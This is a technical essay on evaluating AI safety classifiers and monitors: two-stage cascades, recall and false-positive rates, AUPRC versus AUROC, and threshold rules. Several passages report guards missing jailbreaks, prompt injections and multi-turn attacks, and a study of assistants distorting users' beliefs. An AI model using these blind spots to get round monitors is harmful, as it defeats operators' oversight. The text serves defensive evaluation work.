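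The probe's clear benefit is that it uses less compute. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% of the earlier published system, but slightly higher than that of the two designs just before it. Anthropic measured this rate in a month-long trial of the classifiers on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, almost exactly the share that the gate flags in the worked example. Of 100,000 requests, about 5,500 would go to the second stage and 50 would end in a refusal. Even if all 50 refusals were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, half that of the example's two-stage system.

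Recall is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained. The evidence comes from the testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. No tester found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results support the claim that the final system, which uses less compute, is about as robust as its predecessors, but they hardly show that it is more robust. At the previous cascade's rate, the testers' 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be due to chance.

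The combined score seems to help because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and averaging them caught more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the same test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. In a cascade, this mainly adds computation, as long as the second stage classifies those requests as harmless.

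### A topic filter followed by a reasoning model

The first tier of OpenAI's monitor for biological threats is a fast classifier that decides whether text concerns biology, which is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. Anything related to biology goes to a reasoning model, which decides where a response falls in a list of biological-threat categories and whether the user may see it. The system can act before the monitored model answers, but it is not purely a prompt gate because it scans that model's calls to outside tools and final answer as well as user messages.

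OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. Measured recall was 96.0% and precision was 73.7%. For the reasoning model, the company reports 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision.

The system's overall recall can't be found by multiplying the two recalls, which gives 80%, because they were measured on different kinds of content. The first tier's recall is for biology-related content in a sample resembling production traffic, with labels that OpenAI generated automatically. The reasoning model's recall is for dangerous content in a deliberately hard set that experts labelled by hand. That set included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so 83.8% probably understates how well the reasoning model does on ordinary dangerous requests. Calculating the overall recall would require the share of *dangerous* biology content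 that the first tier flags, and the reasoning model's recall on that flagged content. The 4% of biology content that the first tier misses may be mostly trivial, or it may include the unusual phrasings that matter most.

OpenAI has continued to use the design. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the same figures because the company reused both models and did no additional testing of them for GPT-5. In March 2026, OpenAI described an equivalent system for cybersecurity, in which the first tier looks for security topics and the second is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. A topic filter saves computation when most traffic is unrelated to the topic, but on a service for biologists it would send nearly everything to the reasoning model.

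### What the first stage loses

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much a first stage loses. The researchers searched 1.5 million real Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They studied finished conversations instead of gating live ones, but they used a cascade. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of the rest.

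The screener kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the study would have missed more than a tenth of them even if Opus had rated every conversation perfectly. The published rates are therefore probably a little low. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would become about 0.084% if the screener also lost a tenth of these severe cases. A loss of this size hardly changes the conclusions of a survey, but a first stage with 90% recall would be a serious weakness in a gate that protects against severe harm.

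Losses can be much larger when prompts differ from those the first stage learned from. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a three-stage chain built to save money on graphics processors (GPUs). A list of text patterns catches obvious attacks. A classifier that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) and uses the frequencies of words and character sequences handles most of the rest. It forwards a prompt to the third stage, a small neural network on a GPU, only when the prompt's score is close to the decision boundary. The CPU classifier costs $2.77 per million prompts and the neural network $6.80, though the neural network is faster.

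Only 1.9% of prompts like those in the training data reached the neural network. Majhi and colleagues then tested the chain on 3,196 attack prompts from five sources that were not in the CPU classifier's training data. The neural network alone caught 97.5% of them, but the whole chain caught only 40%. The CPU classifier gave most of the attacks low scores because their vocabulary was new to it, so they never reached the neural network. The 97.5% figure may be too high, since the neural network's training seems to have included altered prompts from the same five sources, but the chain missed most of the attacks either way.

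Majhi and colleagues' counts imply that the CPU classifier confidently passed at most 1,910 attacks (60%). They report 2,307 (72.2%), but the neural network recovered 397 of those, so at least that many must have reached it. Either way, the usual rule of escalating uncertain cases gave little protection, because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong.

The chain had a different problem on a collection of toxic comments. GuardChain's standard setting forwards everything that scores within 0.15 of the decision threshold. The CPU classifier's best threshold on this collection was 0.15, so the forwarded band ran from 0.00 to 0.30. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the CPU classifier could not clear any comment on its own. Most comments went to the neural network, and the average time per comment rose to 74.5 milliseconds, compared with 58.6 for a margin of 0.05. The extra checks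 raised F1 from 0.773 to 0.797.

High-recall gates are especially prone to this problem because their thresholds are set low. Centring the band on 0.5, as the formula in the GuardChain paper's main text does, would be worse for recall. The band would run from 0.35 to 0.65, and the chain would pass prompts scoring between 0.15 and 0.35 that the CPU classifier alone would have flagged. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the lower and upper thresholds separately, as Google DeepMind did.

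### How much the second stage can change

A second classifier can also be accurate and still make almost no difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found this in a gateway they had built to screen language models' calls to outside tools. They ran 25,000 prompts through it, half of them malicious. The early stages forwarded 7,453 borderline prompts, 96.8% of them malicious, to a neural classifier. The gateway blocked every prompt the classifier labeled malicious, and it also blocked those labeled harmless unless several other conditions held.

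Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the classifier's influence by comparing a run in which its verdict was fixed at "malicious" with one in which it was fixed at "harmless". Only 152 decisions differed, all of them on attacks. No classifier in that position could therefore have done better than one that labelled everything malicious.

They then installed Prompt Guard 2, a much better classifier. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts among those forwarded to it, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed in total. When they put the same classifier in an earlier stage that helps decide which prompts go forward, 1,015 decisions changed, and both recall and the false-positive rate improved slightly.

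Switching off a classifier and counting the lost detections, the usual way to test a component, would have been misleading here. Between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on what the gateway did with the prompts that the missing classifier would have classified. Most of the 674 changes came from the gateway treating those prompts differently and had little to do with the classifier's own classifications.

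This gateway had unusually strict rules for releasing prompts, and its developers generated about four-fifths of the test prompts themselves. Their simulation with public classifiers gave a more favourable result. In it, Prompt Guard 2 forwarded a set of prompts, 48% of them malicious, to Llama Guard 3, which made 972 more correct decisions than blocking the whole set would have. In both cases, a second stage can improve on blocking every forwarded prompt by at most one correct decision for each harmless prompt it is allowed to release.

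In the worked example that limit is high, because the gate forwards 4,975 harmless prompts. The second classifier releases about 4,875 of them, but it also wrongly releases about 25 harmful ones. If the gate's false-positive rate were 0.05% instead of 5%, it would forward only about 50 harmless prompts along with the 490 harmful ones. The second classifier could prevent at most about 50 unnecessary refusals, and it would still release about 25 harmful prompts. For severe harms, an operator with such a gate would probably do better to block flagged prompts outright.

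## What does AUPRC measure, and what does it leave out?

The choice between blocking flagged prompts and rechecking them depends on the gate's recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the operator uses. Developers of guard models often publish a different figure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall at every threshold into one number between 0 and 1. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, with most weight on the top of the ranking. A high-recall gate has its threshold much further down the ranking, so AUPRC can be a poor guide to its performance.

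### From ten prompts to one number

Suppose a gate scores ten prompts, three of them harmful. The harmful prompts have the first, third and fourth highest scores. A developer starts with a threshold that flags only the top prompt, notes the recall and precision, and then lowers the threshold one prompt at a time.

| Prompts flagged | Latest prompt | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
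| 1 | Harmful | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Harmless | 33% | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | Harmful | 67% | 67% | 14% |
| 4 | Harmful | 100% | 75% | 14% |
| 5 | Harmless | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | Harmless | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The precision-recall curve plots these pairs, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. As the threshold falls, recall rises or stays the same. Precision can rise or fall, because every newly flagged harmless prompt lowers it and a newly flagged harmful one usually raises it.

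Developers usually compute the area as average precision, which multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds up the results. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the formula:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

Here $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision at the $n$th threshold, counting down from the highest. Only harmful prompts raise recall, so only three rows of the example count, and each adds a third:

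$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = 0.806$$

A gate that ranked the three harmful prompts highest would score 1. The six harmless prompts below fourth place do not affect the result, and adding a thousand more below fourth place would not change it.

Average precision also leaves out the scores' values, because it depends only on their order. If the developer halved every score, average precision would stay at 0.806, but a threshold of 0.6 would no longer flag anything. An operator therefore can't use AUPRC to choose a threshold or to check whether the scores are calibrated.

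### Why the test set's prevalence matters

A classifier with no information ranks prompts at random, so at any threshold the share of harmful prompts among those flagged is about the same as in the whole test set. The precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height, and the area under it equals the prevalence (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). Such a classifier scores 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.005 on traffic like that in the worked example.

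Good classifiers also have a lower AUPRC when harmful prompts are rare, because their precision falls, as it did in the worked example. The next table shows that gate's precision alongside the AUPRC of a classifier with no information.

| Prevalence | Precision of the gate | AUPRC with no information |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95% | 0.500 |
| 3.6% | 42% | 0.036 |
| 0.5% | 9% | 0.005 |

The middle row is close to Mishra and colleagues' test set, where Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.052 without the response, which is barely above chance there and lower than is possible on a balanced test set.

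It would be impossible because even the worst ranking earns some area. If a classifier puts every harmless prompt above every harmful one, it still flags all the harmful prompts in the end, and precision then equals the prevalence. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived this minimum for a prevalence of $\pi$:

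$$\text{AUPRC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

The minimum AUPRC is 0.005 when 1% of prompts are harmful and 0.307 when half are. A developer who starts at 1% and discards harmless examples until the test set is balanced raises the minimum by about 0.3 without changing the classifier. The effect is stronger at high recall. Under the same formula, the worst possible ranking on a balanced set still gets 47% of the available area between 80% and 100% recall.

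Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum possible AUPRC and rescaling, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best 1. They say this reduces the effect of prevalence but doesn't remove it. A classifier with no information would still score 0.28 on a balanced set and 0.005 at 1% prevalence, so rescaled values from test sets with different prevalence remain hard to compare.

*Llama Guard* reports an AUPRC for prompts of 0.945 on its developers' own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. About 48% of the developers' prompts were unsafe, against about 7% in ToxicChat. AUPRC tends to be lower when unsafe prompts are rarer, so some of that drop would have appeared even if the model had distinguished safe from unsafe prompts equally well in both sets. The rest may come from ToxicChat's different definition of harm, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each cause contributed.

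Comparisons within one table can have the same problem. For prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.798 for Llama Guard and 0.035 for OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard had to separate weapons prompts from all others, including other harmful ones, while OpenAI's service had to separate them only from harmless ones. By the counts for the full collection, weapons prompts made up 1.2% of the first test and 2.2% of the second. OpenAI's service did little better than chance even on the easier test. The gap is too large for the mismatch to explain, but if it were smaller, it would be hard to say which classifier was better.

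### Ties and straight lines

Several of the guards described earlier return only a label or a few distinct scores. Prompts with the same score cross the threshold together, so a guard with three score values has at most three points on its curve. The area under the curve then depends heavily on how the software connects those points.

In the extreme case, a gate gives every prompt the same score. On a test set with 3.6% prevalence, the only threshold that flags anything flags every prompt, so recall is 100%, precision is 3.6%, and average precision is 0.036, as it should be for a gate that has learned nothing.

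Some programs instead connect the points with straight lines and calculate the area underneath with the trapezoid rule. A line needs a second point, and scikit-learn's *precision_recall_curve*, for example, adds one at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 so that the graph starts on the vertical axis, although no threshold produces that point. The area under the line from there to the gate's real result is (1 + 0.036) / 2 = 0.518, which could be mistaken for mediocre performance.

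The error is just as large for a useful gate. If the gate in the worked example returned only "safe" or "unsafe", its average precision at 0.5% prevalence would be 0.088, but joining the points on its precision-recall curve with straight lines would give an area of 0.535.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why it is wrong to draw straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve. Suppose a test set has 20 harmful prompts. One threshold catches 5 of them with 5 false alarms, for a precision of 50%, and a lower threshold catches 10 with 30 false alarms, for a precision of 25%. Between the two, each extra catch adds five false alarms, so a threshold that caught 7 harmful prompts would have 15 false alarms and a precision of 32%. A straight line would give 40%. In their most extreme example, with 433 positives among some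 56,600 cases, the straight line gives an area of 0.50 and the correct curve gives 0.031.

The choice of software can also determine which classifier wins a comparison. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten common tools on a classifier that only labelled blood cells as belonging to a certain type or not. The tools gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. In data from a medical prediction contest with 13 teams, one team came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings. One tool breaks ties by the order of the input file, so a developer who happened to list the harmful examples first would get a better result.

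Chen and colleagues studied the versions available in August 2023, and some of the tools may have improved since. Their advice to avoid straight lines between points on the curve, and to state the program, its version and the method, still seems right for guard models. A bad method raises AUPRC most for a guard with few distinct scores, so readers should be especially wary of comparisons between such a guard and one with finely graded scores.

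A related mistake affects single operating points. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) re-examined DonkeyRail, a public classifier that checks whether an AI agent's reply copies text from the records it has read. The developers' code estimated the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between the thresholds on another curve. For the simplest version of the classifier, which has only two distinct scores, this gave 50%. Xiao instead counted the flagged examples, which is easier and avoids this error, and found 23 false alarms in 1,500, or 1.5%. Either recall or the false-positive rate was wrong in all 21 published configurations.

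### AUROC and fixed operating points

The main alternative to AUPRC is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. In the ten-prompt example, the gate correctly orders 19 of the 21 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so its AUROC is 0.905. A classifier with no information has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence.

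The two areas are more closely related than they look. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both as averages over the harmful prompts. For each harmful prompt, set the threshold $t$ at its score and measure the false-positive rate. If $F(t)$ is the share of all prompts flagged at that threshold, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{average of } \text{FPR}(t)$$

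$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi) \times \text{average of } \frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}$$

In the example, the false-positive rates at the three harmful prompts are 0, 1/7 and 1/7. AUROC weights the last two equally. AUPRC divides the first 1/7 by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, because the gate has flagged three of the ten prompts at the first and four at the second. The same false-positive rate therefore lowers AUPRC less when the gate has flagged more prompts.

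That difference in weight becomes very large over a long ranking. If ten prompts are ranked with the two harmful ones in second and last place, AUPRC is 0.35 and AUROC is 0.44. Moving either harmful prompt up one place raises AUROC to 0.50. But moving the upper one to first place raises AUPRC to 0.60, while moving the lower one to ninth raises it only to 0.36. The first change doesn't help an operator who has to catch both harmful prompts, because the gate must still flag all eight harmless prompts to reach the last one. The second change removes one false alarm.

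Neither area shows how a classifier performs at a particular threshold, so developers also report single operating points. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) suits an operator who must limit false alarms, for example because the gate blocks prompts outright, while FPR at a fixed recall suits one who must limit misses. Research on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data often uses FPR at a fixed recall. For example, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports FPR at 95% recall. Developers of a high-recall gate need to report FPR at the gate's own target recall, such as 98%.

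A detector can have a high area under the curve and still perform badly at the threshold where it is used. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal state to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On several families of attack, AUROC was high but recall at the chosen threshold was low. The detector MTK caught 11.2% of the attacks in one family and 0.7% in another when its threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on real users' prompts.

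Results at a single operating point depend on few examples. On a test set with 250 harmful prompts, 98% recall means five misses, and one mislabelled prompt near the bottom of the ranking can move the threshold and the false-positive rate considerably. AUPRC uses every harmful prompt and is usually steadier, which is a fair reason to report both. But it is of limited use to an operator when it mostly reflects parts of the curve where the gate won't run.

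### When the higher AUPRC belongs to the worse gate

Comparing two gates can show how far the measures may diverge. Both screen the 100,000 daily prompts of the worked example, 500 of which are harmful, and both give only three scores. Gate A gives its top score to 400 harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones, but it has trouble with the other 100 harmful prompts, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly. Gate B makes more mistakes than Gate A at the top score and fewer at lower scores. At 98% recall, Gate B's false-positive rate is 5%, as in the earlier example.

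| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless prompts flagged at 80% recall | 100 | 3,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged at 98% recall | 29,850 | 4,975 |
| FPR at 98% recall | 30% | 5% |
| Precision at 98% recall | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| AUPRC at 0.5% prevalence | 0.643 | 0.110 |
| AUPRC on a balanced test set | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| AUROC | 0.960 | 0.970 |

Gate A's AUPRC on this traffic is almost six times Gate B's, and nearly all of it (0.640 out of 0.643) comes from the first 400 harmful prompts. An operator who needs 98% recall would still be much better off with Gate B, because with Gate A the second classifier would have to examine 30,340 prompts a day instead of 5,465.

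An operator who blocks outright and can accept 80% recall should choose Gate A, which would wrongly refuse 100 prompts a day instead of 3,000. The curves cross somewhere between 80% and 98% recall, so choosing the gate with the higher AUPRC would be wrong for one of the two operators.

On the balanced test set, the gates rank in the opposite order. Prevalence can therefore change both the AUPRC values and which gate scores higher, even when each gate's recall and false-positive rate at every threshold stay the same. When the test has few harmless prompts, both gates have high precision at the top of the ranking, so Gate A's advantage there adds little to its AUPRC.

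AUROC is also an unreliable way to choose between the gates, even though it is higher for Gate B in the table. If Gate A improved in the middle of its ranking, so that its FPR at 98% recall fell from 30% to 10%, its AUROC would rise to about 0.980 and exceed Gate B's. Gate A would still flag twice as many harmless prompts as Gate B at the recall the operator needs.

### Is AUPRC better when harm is rare?

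Many papers justify AUPRC by saying that it suits data in which one class is rare. ROC curves do have a problem with such data. Davis and Goadrich observed that when harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, a large change in the number of false alarms barely moves the false-positive rate. In the worked example, 1,000 extra false alarms a day would raise that rate by only one percentage point, which would hardly show on a ROC curve. Precision would clearly fall, because the extra false alarms would outnumber all the harmful prompts by two to one.

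Davis and Goadrich also proved that a classifier's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information about a given test set. Every point on one corresponds to a point on the other, except at zero recall. If one classifier's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere in one plot, it is in the other plot too. The two areas can therefore rank classifiers differently only when the curves cross. In the paper's example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking puts over half the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038.

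Saito and Rehmsmeier used simulations and real data to argue for precision-recall plots. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed more positives at the top of its ranking. The difference between them was clear in the precision-recall plot. When they raised the number of negatives from 1,000 to 10,000, the weaker classifier's precision at 50% recall fell from about 75% to about 25%, while its ROC curve stayed the same.

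The real data came from tools that search genomes for genes of a certain type. On a test with 111 genuine genes among some 13,500 candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, at 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist who can test only a few candidates in the laboratory would care most about the highest-ranked ones, so AUPRC is a sensible measure for that purpose.

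McDermott and colleagues accept that the measures differ but deny that AUPRC is preferable just because positives are rare. They base the choice on which mistakes do more harm. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are worse, as in choosing molecules for an expensive trial. When misses are worse, as in early cancer screening, they recommend AUROC, because the threshold will be low and fixing errors at the top of the ranking won't change who is missed. A high-recall gate is like the cancer test because its main purpose is also to avoid misses.

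They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation, used 144 times, argues that the precision-recall *curve* may be more informative when classes are unbalanced, but it never recommends the *area* under the curve for choosing between models.

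McDermott and colleagues also object that AUPRC can favor one group over another. When harm is more common in one group, the corrections that raise AUPRC most tend to be in that group, because its members fill the top of the ranking. They proved a version of this for an extreme case and simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Choosing improvements by AUPRC helped the first group far more, and in the more realistic simulation it made the ranking within the second group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both. Results were mixed on four real datasets with smaller differences in prevalence, though the effect grew with the difference. An operator whose users write in several languages might see the same effect if harmful prompts are much rarer in some of them, but nobody in this literature seems to have tested that on a gate.

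For high-recall gates, McDermott and colleagues have the better argument against AUPRC, but AUROC, their alternative, also has weaknesses. They say that when misses are harmful, a measure should give more weight to corrections among low-scoring examples. AUROC counts every correction equally, including those far above the threshold. An older complaint also still applies: an AUROC of 0.97 looks excellent even when 91% of flags are false alarms. McDermott and colleagues correctly reply that this is irrelevant to choosing between two models, but an operator also has to decide whether the better model is good enough to use. The FPR at the required recall, converted to precision at the operator's own prevalence, is a more direct test of that than either area.

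### How guard models came to report AUPRC

The practice of evaluating guard models by AUPRC comes from content moderation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan and colleagues adopted the metric from a 2023 paper by Markov and colleagues on OpenAI's moderation classifier. They said it focuses on the unsafe class and is useful for choosing a threshold that balances precision and recall. The second benefit comes from the full precision-recall curve, because the area alone doesn't identify a threshold.

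The choice of AUPRC left out Microsoft's moderation service, which returned a severity from 0 to 6, and GPT-4, which returned no score. Inan and colleagues instead compared them with Llama Guard on precision, recall and F1 in an appendix. For Microsoft's service, they tried each severity level as a threshold and kept the one with the best average precision on each dataset. Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the service look better than it would in use, because an operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic.

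More recent work tends to report AUPRC alongside other measures or drop it. Chu and colleagues report it for TWGuard together with precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports AUPRC, AUROC and recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that harmless prompts dominate real traffic and even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. It sets thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the harmful and harmless classes. None of these measures gives the false-positive rate at a fixed high recall, which the operator of a high-recall gate would want to know first.

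*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, evaluates guard models separately on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers. It reports the false-positive rate (FPR), the false-negative rate (the share of unsafe content missed) and F1. Researchers can compute these metrics from labels alone, which lets them compare more guards, but only at the threshold each developer chose. If one guard has 90% recall and a 2% FPR and another has 95% recall and a 6% FPR, researchers need the guards' scores to compare them at equal recall.

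All these measures also depend on what the labels record. The labels in DonkeyRail's main test set matched the presence of a particular role-play phrase, and the classifier's AUROC on that set was 0.998. In a new experiment, Xiao labelled an agent's output as harmful if the next two agents carried out an injected instruction. The AUROC was 0.76 among outputs from agents that had read such an instruction, and 0.53 when Xiao compared the harmful outputs with legitimate replies that users had asked for. The new outputs also differed from the old ones in other ways, so the new labels can't explain the whole drop. Still, 0.53 is barely better than guessing, and an operator could not have predicted it from the original 0.998.

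## How is the threshold set?

A gate needs a single threshold, which AUPRC and AUROC do not provide. An operator chooses it by scoring a set of labelled prompts, called the selection set, and applying a rule to the scores. Some rules fix the recall or the false-positive rate. Others maximise a summary metric such as F1, or weigh the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm. These rules can give very different thresholds for the same gate.

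### A recall floor or a false-positive budget

A recall floor is the lowest recall the operator will accept. Suppose the selection set has 500 harmful prompts and the floor is 98%, so the gate may miss ten of them. The operator sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the eleventh. The ten prompts below it pass, and the gate flags the other 490. This threshold is a low quantile of the harmful scores.

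The rule uses only the order of the scores, so the scores don't need to be calibrated, and it doesn't matter how common harmful prompts are. It assumes that future harmful prompts will resemble the 500 used to set the threshold. It also doesn't use harmless prompts, so the operator has to count false alarms separately and may find that the gate flags a third of all traffic.

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a recall rule of this kind among its methods for measures of language-model quality. Another listed method uses the mean score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by √n. That method would be wrong for a recall floor because the interval expresses uncertainty about the average score and narrows as the data grow, so it doesn't locate the lowest 2% of scores.

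The operator can instead set the threshold from a false-positive budget, the share of harmless prompts the gate may flag. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones, and some operators may use ordinary traffic without labelling it. If 0.5% of that traffic is harmful, 10,000 prompts include 50 harmful ones, most of them with scores near the top. Up to half of the 100 highest-scoring prompts are then harmful, so the threshold is set too high and the gate misses more harmful prompts than it needs to.

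When a classifier scores the same conversation or task many times, a single high score raises an alarm. *DreamGuard* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents, therefore sets its threshold from the highest score in each safe run and keeps it fixed for testing. Applying the false-alarm budget to individual scores would cause far more false alarms per run than the operator intended.

A low limit on false positives requires many harmless examples, because only the few highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reset the thresholds of several guards on 71 harmless robot instructions so that each guard flagged one (1.4%). Each threshold therefore depended on the one or two highest-scoring instructions. With at most two of the 71 flagged, between 50% and 90% of runs with the subtler harmful instructions got past every guard. With seven flagged, the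 range fell to 13–62%, but some guards also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions.

### When the floor and the budget conflict

An operator who wants both a recall floor and a false-positive budget can compute a threshold for each. Any threshold at or below the first meets the recall floor, and any threshold at or above the second stays within the false-positive budget. If the second is lower than the first, any threshold between them meets both requirements, and one near the lower end leaves some margin on recall.

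The minimum recall determines the highest threshold the gate can use, and the false-positive limit determines the lowest. If the highest is below the lowest, no threshold can meet both requirements. The gate in the worked example has a 5% false-positive rate at 98% recall, so it can't meet a 98% recall minimum and a 1% false-positive limit together. Choosing a threshold between the two is the worst response because it fails both requirements.

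A minimum recall and a limit on false alarms often conflict. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested guards on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. They set each threshold so that the guard stopped 5% of harmless conversations. WildGuard, reading only the user's prompts, then failed to stop 2.4% of one set of machine-written attacks in time, but 69.8% of attacks based on prompts from human testers. Qwen3Guard missed 28.8% and 84.9%. None of the guards could stop 98% of the attacks in either set while stopping only 5% of harmless conversations, although WildGuard came close on the first set.

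*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also found that a guard's accuracy depends on the kind of harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations by AI agents while wrongly blocking 9% of permitted cases. It caught only 54% of injected instructions while wrongly blocking 10% of permitted cases. Changing the threshold only moves a guard along its ROC curve, so catching more violations generally means wrongly blocking more permitted cases.

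The operator therefore has to give up one requirement or change the system. The choice between keeping the recall floor and keeping the false-positive limit depends on the harm, with severe harms favouring the floor and milder ones the limit. Adding a second classifier lets the operator keep the floor and apply the limit to the whole chain, which wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless prompts in the earlier example. Otherwise, the operator needs a better classifier or a narrower policy to meet both requirements.

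### F1, Youden's index and the cost rule

Other rules try to balance the two kinds of error. In counts, F1 is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{catches}}{2 \times \text{catches} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Youden's index is recall minus the false-positive rate. For either measure, the operator calculates the value at every possible threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest value. Under the cost rule, the operator picks the threshold with the lowest total cost of errors. The next table applies all three methods to Gates A and B from the discussion of AUPRC, for 100,000 prompts a day, assuming that a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm.

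| | Gate A, 80% recall | Gate A, 98% recall | Gate B, 80% recall | Gate B, 98% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misses | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 100 | 29,850 | 3,000 | 4,975 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 5,100 | 30,350 | 8,000 | 5,475 |

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 gives both gates 80% recall, even though a lower threshold for Gate B would prevent 90 more misses a day while adding 1,975 false alarms. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so it is a poor way to set the threshold for a gate against severe harm.

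When scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can never be above 0.5. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result. Flagging one more prompt with probability of harm *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which is the number of flagged prompts plus the number of harmful ones. F1 therefore rises only if *p* is more than half the current F1.

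When the threshold is chosen to maximize F1, the threshold for one prompt depends on which other prompts are in the test. A useless classifier also gets the lowest possible threshold. For example, if every prompt has a score of 0.005, equal to the prevalence, F1 is highest when the classifier flags everything. Lipton and colleagues regard this as undesirable when the harmful class is rare, and a gate that blocks flagged prompts would shut down the service by blocking all of them.

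Youden's index is more compatible with high recall, but it implicitly assumes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With calibrated scores, maximising it means flagging every prompt whose probability of harm is at least the prevalence. At 0.5% prevalence, this is the right policy if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. On a balanced test set, the same calculation implies that the two are equally bad.

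The cost rule makes the ratio explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is at least as good when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

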